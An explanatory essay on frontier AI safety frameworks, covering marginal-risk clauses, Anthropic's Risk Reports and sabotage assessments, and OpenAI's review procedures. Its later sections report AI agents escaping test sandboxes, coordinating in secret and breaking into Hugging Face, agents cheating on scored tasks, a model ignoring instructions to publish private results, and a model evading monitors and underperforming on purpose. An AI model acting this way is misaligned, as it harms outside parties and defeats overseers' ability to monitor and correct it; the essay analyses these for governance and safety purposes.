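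The wording of a risk level can also merge the two stages. In the Microsoft framework that METR quotes, a model is a "low" risk for weapons if it doesn't respond to questions about them or gives only public information. A model that knew a great deal about weapons but refused to share it would fit this description. Microsoft can avoid this mistake by removing the refusals before testing. METR lists Microsoft among the companies that address full elicitation, so the problem may be more in the wording than in the practice.

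### Lowering safeguards when a rival has none

Some frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's clause allowed it to lower its own requirements if another company had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. If Anthropic lowered its requirements, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

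OpenAI set more conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the other company has released such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. To avoid what it called a "race to the bottom on safety", it must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's clause did not require it to remain more protective than its competitor.

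Google DeepMind treats competitors' models as an ordinary part of its residual-risk assessment. If another public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It can also judge its protection against theft adequate if that protection matches what other developers use for similar models. The company doesn't have to announce that it relied on either argument.

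The argument for these clauses is that safeguards burden honest researchers without making anyone safer if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's unprotected model. A strict developer might also lose customers to a careless one, leaving more people with the less safe product.

The objection is that each developer can be right about its own model while together they make everyone less safe. Suppose 100 people a year want help with a weapon, and two companies offer equally capable models. If both models are well protected, 5 of the 100 get the help they need. If either is unprotected, all 100 can use that one and get help. Once one company leaves its model unprotected, the other can truthfully say that its own safeguards make no difference, even though protecting both models would have stopped 95 people from getting help.

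The least careful developer can therefore set the standard for the rest. OpenAI's conditions require it to keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's, but they don't specify by how much. Every company with the same rule could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the worst developer's. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic committed to restoring the stricter safeguards if the competitor improved, so the model with relaxed safeguards might then become the easiest one to misuse.

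The argument also assumes that the two models are interchangeable. A competitor's model might score as well on general benchmarks but be worse at the laboratory coaching a novice needs. The company making this comparison would be the same one that wants to relax its safeguards.

How convincing the clauses are depends largely on whether one developer's restraint influences the others. Google DeepMind argues that some protections have limited benefit to society unless the whole industry adopts them. That is a good reason to want common rules, but a weaker one for a single company to lower its standards, because doing so removes an example that regulators and competitors could follow. Anthropic's promise to lobby for regulation partly addressed this problem, but a company can relax a filter in a day, while lobbying might take years.

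### Judging one's own product

The developer that makes money from releasing a model also chooses the tests, interprets unclear results, sets the pass marks and signs the approval. OpenAI and Anthropic reached different decisions on similarly mixed results for o3 and Opus 4. When the evidence allows either decision, commercial pressure can determine the outcome even if everyone acts honestly and makes no visible error.

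Board oversight brings in people who don't run the product. OpenAI's arrangement is formally stronger than Anthropic's was, because its framework expressly allows the board to reverse a decision. But directors rely heavily on management's reports, so although they can ask why a test result was close to the limit, they can't easily discover that the staff should have run a different test.

Employees are better placed to notice that kind of problem. Anthropic promised to let them report breaches of its policy anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. They could take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to board members. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. It shared summaries of the reports with employees, and nearly complete versions with some of them, to help them judge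 the decisions.

Meta is developing a similar protocol, with confidential reports and protection for employees who make them in good faith. All reports will reach the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance team. The two officials also approve models, so an employee who objects to an approval would be reporting it partly to the people who gave it.

Meta also keeps some of its safety tests away from the teams that train its models. This makes it harder for those teams to raise a score, deliberately or accidentally, without making the model safer. It doesn't help with the later decision about what the score means.

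Publication lets people with no stake in a release examine the developer's reasoning. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasons for major deployments, along with information about the safeguards on models beyond the High threshold. Meta's reports are supposed to cover how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, what access they had, and why the company removed any information. Google DeepMind makes a narrower promise, saying it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Critics can find weak arguments in public reports, but they usually see the reports only after the model is available.

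Independent comparisons put some pressure on developers to improve these arrangements. In its December 2025 survey, METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve frameworks. The survey recorded only whether a company addresses the subject, so a board with the power to reverse a release and a general promise of oversight can both count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, goes further by having an independent panel grade the companies. The graders can compare published rules and results, but they don't have access to the internal reports, so they can't check whether the evidence supported the decision to release.

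## Why did Anthropic replace its two reports with one risk report?

Anthropic could use its Capability Report and Safeguards Report only if it could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, it could no longer do this confidently for automated AI research. That February, it replaced the two reports with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers a model's abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk together. In the same revision, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, but for a separate reason: it no longer believed that pausing on its own would necessarily make the world safer.

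### A threshold that tests couldn't settle

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own aims, and explain how it had reduced them. A model that does much of a company's research could corrupt that research, including the safety tests of later models.

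Anthropic could conclude that earlier models had not crossed the threshold partly because those models failed hard software tasks. This became much harder with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Much of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic used the survey in its first Risk Report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's research had shown that people judge such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests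 of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Whether a model could replace a colleague was also a difficult question for staff to answer. A model may write code far faster than any junior researcher and still lack the judgement to notice that an experiment has gone wrong, and reasonable people will weigh speed against judgement differently. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before it replaced anyone.

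### Arguing about sabotage instead

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore wrote one for Opus 4.6, even though it had not found that the model crossed the threshold. The report assessed whether the model, working inside the company, could do something that made a later catastrophe more likely. Crossing the threshold would have raised the same question.

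Anthropic had already piloted a risk report on its summer 2025 models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk of sabotage at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR examined that conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 again concluded that the risk was very low. It argued that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect a hidden harmful aim. Tests of the model's behaviour found no dangerous, coherent aims and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. According to the report, the model wasn't able to undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. Anthropic also relied on its security and monitoring.

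With this approach, Anthropic no longer had to find the exact point at which a model equals a junior researcher, but it still had to judge the model's abilities. If Opus 4.6 had been able to deceive its testers, their failure to find a harmful aim would have been weak evidence that it had none. The sabotage report therefore assessed capabilities and mitigations in one argument, and the new policy extended this method to other threats.

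### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and the company had revised it four times by July. The policy has thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 2.2 covered, no longer have a threshold.

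For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are nearly the same for known weapons. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced for Claude Opus 4, and it expects to meet its recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans differ more for automated research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to stop malicious insiders, including its chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is mostly a list of work it will do: ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development, tests for misalignment, and attacks on its own safeguards. The company could finish all of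 this and still fall short of what it recommends, and it says it can't guarantee safety at that level on its own.

Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards for future models in advance because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. This avoids tying the company to a control that may turn out to be useless. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and says that outside bodies should ideally decide.

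Anthropic sets out its detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding and Anthropic can change them, though it tries not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. One goal was to build a method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

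### What became of each stage

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps most of the questions that version 2.2 asked but attaches different consequences to the answers:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment | A Capability Report argues that the model is far enough below a threshold; if Anthropic can't show this, it acts as though the model has crossed | The Risk Report presents the evidence on abilities and says whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the threshold |
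| Mitigation assessment | A Safeguards Report argues that the protections meet a set standard | The Risk Report describes the protections, estimates the remaining risk and says whether the benefits justify it |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic must restrict deployment and, if it can't protect the weights, pause training | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
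| Timing | A full assessment after a large rise in capability or six months | A report every three to six months, with separate analyses of significantly more capable or riskier models |
| Approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case relies heavily on marginal risk |

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also explain any important changes in safeguards since the previous report. In the first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed the models' abilities, then the safeguards, then the overall risk for each threat.

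Under version 2.2, the two executives read the reports before deciding on a release. A Risk Report may now appear months after the release of a model it covers, so the model's system card has to explain the release decision at the time. But the board and the Trust now have a veto that they lacked before. Anthropic needs their approval of the report if its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

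### The thresholds in use

The September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that Anthropic still sorts models by threshold. The company treated the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons as reached, and the one for novel weapons as not reached. For Opus 4, it had said only that it couldn't rule out the threshold for known weapons.

That May, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons to cover only the replacement of scarce experts. But it also widened the threshold by lowering the scale of harm required. Version 3.0 required a catastrophe "far beyond" COVID-19, whereas the current version includes one of comparable size.

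### What the August 2026 report concluded

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best tests had saturated.

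In the report, Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, a system it uses internally and doesn't plan to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment shows how the two assessments have merged. It separates misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The risk from each is the product of three quantities:

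risk = *p* × *h* × *u*

where *p* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *h* is the harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that the safeguards would not prevent.

Suppose one developer puts *p* at 10% and has safeguards that stop 90% of the harm, so *u* is 10%. Another puts *p* at 1% and has no safeguards, so *u* is 100%. If the possible harm *h* is the same for both, both estimate their risk at 1% of *h*. But the second developer depends entirely on its estimate of *p*. If the true value is 10%, its risk is ten times as high as it thought. A developer that had to defend its safeguards in a separate report would find it harder to overlook this dependence.

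Anthropic mostly uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepted the formula but disputed some of the ratings. Anthropic thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from broad, unknown misalignment. He argued that if such misalignment existed, the company's tests would already have missed it, so its safeguards would probably miss it too. He also found it odd that the report doesn't treat cyberattacks as one of its main threats.

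The report's account of a safeguard failure may be its most useful part. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new policy requires regular reports on noteworthy departures from the safeguards Anthropic has described, so they can cover lapses that happen after a Safeguards Report would have been written. Thezvi had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have kept to itself.

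### When has AI doubled the pace of research?

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the comparison with an entry-level researcher and instead described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. This could mean twice the progress or twice the researcher productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant progress. It rewrote the definition again in July.

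Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects progress that is both twice as fast as it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In that case, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

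The policy's example of a doubling starts from a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one year, so the gain would have to be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

AI progress can speed up much less than researchers' productivity. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). People may overestimate their own gains, and faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

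The confidence interval includes 2, so the measurement can't show whether progress has doubled. Anthropic also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

Under the July rewrite, the threshold also isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but models could do most of the company's research without crossing it. The policy therefore treats possible sabotage by those models as a separate threat, which every Risk Report has to cover.

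METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

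The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling. This is better than waiting for a test result, since a company that acted only after measuring a year of doubled progress would be a year late. But crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic has to carry out its own plan, but the industry-wide recommendations aren't binding.

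### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic admits this had not happened when it changed the policy, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

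Critics objected that Anthropic had made a binding promise discretionary. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the promise to hold back unsafe models "a public commitment". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that people had relied on this promise, and that breaking it would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly, but in the second part of his review he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

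An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. The marginal-risk clause in version 2.2 confirms this. But that version required Anthropic to stop by default, and to justify any exception by what a competitor had done or was about to do. Anthropic now continues by default. The critics are right that this is a substantial change, even though the old promise was weaker than many people believed.

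Anthropic's own experience suggests that one company's restraint can have some influence on others, though the argument about competition also assumes that it has little. When Anthropic reviewed its first policies, it counted as successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks and that laws in California and New York had taken up the idea. It was less satisfied with the slow pace of government action and the lack of agreement about how dangerous models were.

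*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The difficulty of measuring AI research is a good reason to stop relying on a yes-or-no finding, and so to put abilities and safeguards in one report. But it doesn't justify dropping the promise not to proceed if the remaining risk is too high, because Anthropic could have combined the reports and still promised not to proceed if the new report showed such a risk.

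### What applies if Anthropic is ahead

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in one situation. If the company has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This requirement ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

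Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. It then has to match their protections before continuing. If only some competitors are careful, neither rule applies.

Both rules require evidence about other companies' unreleased models and internal safeguards, which those companies have good reason to keep secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this evidence and have to use its judgement. Since November, it has had stronger grounds to say it is about to build such a model, so the first rule now depends mainly on how far its competitors are behind it.

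Since April 2026, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic can also pause when no rule requires it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The rule for a company in the lead is stricter than this pause because it covers development as well as release.

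## What if a model is dangerous before its safeguards have been assessed?

Testing capabilities first and safeguards second assumes that a developer can test a model safely, and that serious harm begins only when people outside the company can use it. Both assumptions proved false at OpenAI in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, copies of two OpenAI models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so an assessment required only before release would never have covered that model.

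### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in software. OpenAI ran it to measure what its models could do and work out which safeguards they would need. To measure their full ability, it switched off the classifiers that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, copies of a model that use software tools and pursue a task by themselves. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet.

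According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They left one another messages in a software service they shared, used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and looked for the answers. Some reasoned that Hugging Face might have them. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used login credentials they had found online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on dozens of its servers and copy private data.

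Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

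OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In its incident report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. An internal team saw some of the messages and the unauthorised internet access later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the employees on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

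OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the breach. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The outside investigators can't explain why those signals didn't, because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

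### Why a test can be as risky as a release

In a test like ExploitGym, the developer gives a capable model a hacking goal, tools and a lot of time, and removes the safeguards that would normally make it stop. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had deliberately switched them off in July. A mitigation assessment of the finished product therefore doesn't cover the risk of running the capability assessment.

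But a developer can measure what a model can do without switching off every safeguard. Refusal training and blocking classifiers lower the model's score, but a sandbox doesn't if the model can solve the task inside it. Nor does a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts staff when the agent attacks something outside the task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company already had such monitors and used them mainly for internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

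OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitors weren't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had therefore decided how closely to watch the test by guessing at the ability the test was supposed to measure.

OpenAI had foreseen part of this danger, warning in its 2025 framework that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. But for models at the High cyber level, the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour only in "large-scale internal deployment", and a capability test doesn't clearly count as one. The first messages also appeared during training, so even a rule that covered tests would have applied too late.

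Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, so better management at OpenAI alone wouldn't solve the problem. Experts disagree about what would. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media (*Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*) that the incident had more to do with infrastructure than with models "going rogue". He wants security limits that an agent can't override. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't be enough as agents become more capable. Brandwine is right that the limits should be outside the model, but the agents in July kept finding new flaws in limits of that kind.

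### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, while still dealing with the break-in, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident.

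By 1 September, OpenAI had positive evidence that Astra had reached the level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In exercises with experts, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

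Anthropic never had evidence this strong about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. But OpenAI could get it only by letting Astra carry out the dangerous activity in a controlled setting. Stronger proof that a model has reached a threshold for cyberattacks requires a test that more closely resembles an attack.

OpenAI then had to address both misuse and harmful actions that nobody had requested. It combined refusals with classifiers and later checks for abuse to counter misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is still a substantial number for the classifiers and later checks to catch.

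To test for unrequested actions, OpenAI added tempting targets to the security systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging because the behaviour tested is close to what went wrong in July. But the tests were simulations, and Astra might behave differently if it recognised that.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the released model gives another reason for caution. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to do badly in evaluations on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra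 broke safety restrictions less often overall.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT users would get it in the following days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this limit would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

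### Did OpenAI follow its rule to halt?

OpenAI continued some work on Astra despite its rule to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, it paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests.

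OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. After two weeks, it resumed with smaller runs under tighter controls. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. In that announcement, OpenAI said it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" and concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

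Whether this satisfied the rule depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI can argue that it specified stronger controls as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and stopped whatever didn't meet them. On this reading, it acted earlier than it had to, because it hadn't yet found that Astra had reached that level. A full halt would also have stopped work on making the model safer and the tests needed to find out how dangerous it was.

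On a stricter reading, OpenAI needed a Critical standard to check the controls against. The 2025 framework describes safeguards for the High level but leaves the Critical standard for later, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It classified Astra as Critical before publishing that update. *Path to Astra* lists many protections and test results, but not how good they had to be. OpenAI also announced that the safeguards were sufficient while a new round of red teaming was still under way. It may have had good reasons for its confidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it chose the standard to fit Astra.

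The Michael Dukakis Institute praises OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but criticizes it for both defining the Critical threshold and deciding whether its model had reached it. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth and speed before safety. These allegations concern the company's general conduct more than the halt rule.

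OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. It had apparently not published the new version by mid-October. The Frontier Governance Framework dates from May, so it isn't the promised version. In November, OpenAI described a new procedure that covers much of what the promised version was supposed to cover.

### A review before each stage

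Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at three stages, and a model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage. OpenAI now assesses capabilities and safeguards each time more people or systems will come into contact with the model, rather than once each before release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
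|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet and the company's messages, code and systems | The model's alignment, controls in the surrounding software, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Mainly alignment and controls in the surrounding software, with monitoring as a further layer |

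OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour while it is being trained, so it limits what the model can reach during that time. Once employees need the model for practical work, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment. The details of internal access come from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post.

Under the new procedure, the review should come before employees start using a model, which addresses a serious gap. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn another unreleased model from internal use after the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI improved the safeguards and gave the model back to its employees, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test for Astra that could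 block internal use.

State laws require much less. California requires large developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a model extensively inside the company, but Transformer points out that the state sets no minimum quality for those safeguards. People outside the company can be hurt, yet they depend on its own review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face incident to an aircraft that crashes during a test flight and kills people on the ground.

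OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Unlike a Safeguards Report on a product, a safety case for a training run has to show that the run itself is safe, including when the model becomes more capable partway through.

The procedure still leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from the board's safety committee, so the company hasn't promised that the group will review every step. A review before each advance is also least useful at the research stage, because there is no earlier stage to learn from. The May training runs and the July tests were both part of that stage.

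OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company had already released a Critical model two months earlier, so high capability alone doesn't explain the decision.

OpenAI relied on restricting who could use GPT-6 Cyber. It rated this model Critical too, and on 5 November gave it to a small group of vetted customers for authorised security work, CNA reported. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for its Daybreak Red programme. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They had also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the widely used Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

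A model that refused this kind of work would be useless to the people it was built for. Vetting customers can keep out criminals, but it doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, as the agents did in July without a malicious user. OpenAI needs separate evidence on that danger even if it trusts every customer.

### How can a developer prepare for an unknown ability?

After July, it is hard to defend testing a dangerous capability before assessing the containment and monitoring around the test. The safeguards on the product can wait until after the test, because a developer can't sensibly design filters against misuse until it knows what the model could help people do, and nobody outside can misuse a model that is still locked in a sandbox.

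Containment is difficult because it has to withstand a model whose capabilities nobody has measured. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems, reach the internet, or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. This is much better than assuming the containment works, but a more capable model may escape even if existing models fail to. The developer could let the new model try to break out, but that test is also dangerous and needs a second layer of containment around the first.

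A developer can also start with smaller experiments and gradually give the model more tools and computing time, as OpenAI did before restarting its largest run in August. This works if a dangerous ability develops gradually enough to give a warning. The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt this, because the agents pooled discoveries across separate tests and could together do more than a test of any single agent would have revealed.

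A developer that can't be sure of containing a model has to be able to detect an escape and stop it. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to IT之家, a central control can then stop the model's output within 35 seconds. If everything works, OpenAI can end a serious escape about an hour after the monitors detect it.

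An hour would have been fast enough in July. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. But OpenAI had already studied this attack closely and improved its monitoring in response, so it should have expected a good result. The margin will also shrink as agents get faster. If a future model needed only 40 minutes to break into another company, staff could follow the procedure exactly and still be too late.

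A real incident on 20 September was a fairer test. A model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and tests of its most capable models for 11 days. The isolation OpenAI had rebuilt after July had failed again, but this time the monitoring caught the escape during the run. This is good evidence for assessing several layers of safeguards together. Monitoring would be weaker protection against a model that hides its intentions, so Astra's ability to evade monitors matters.

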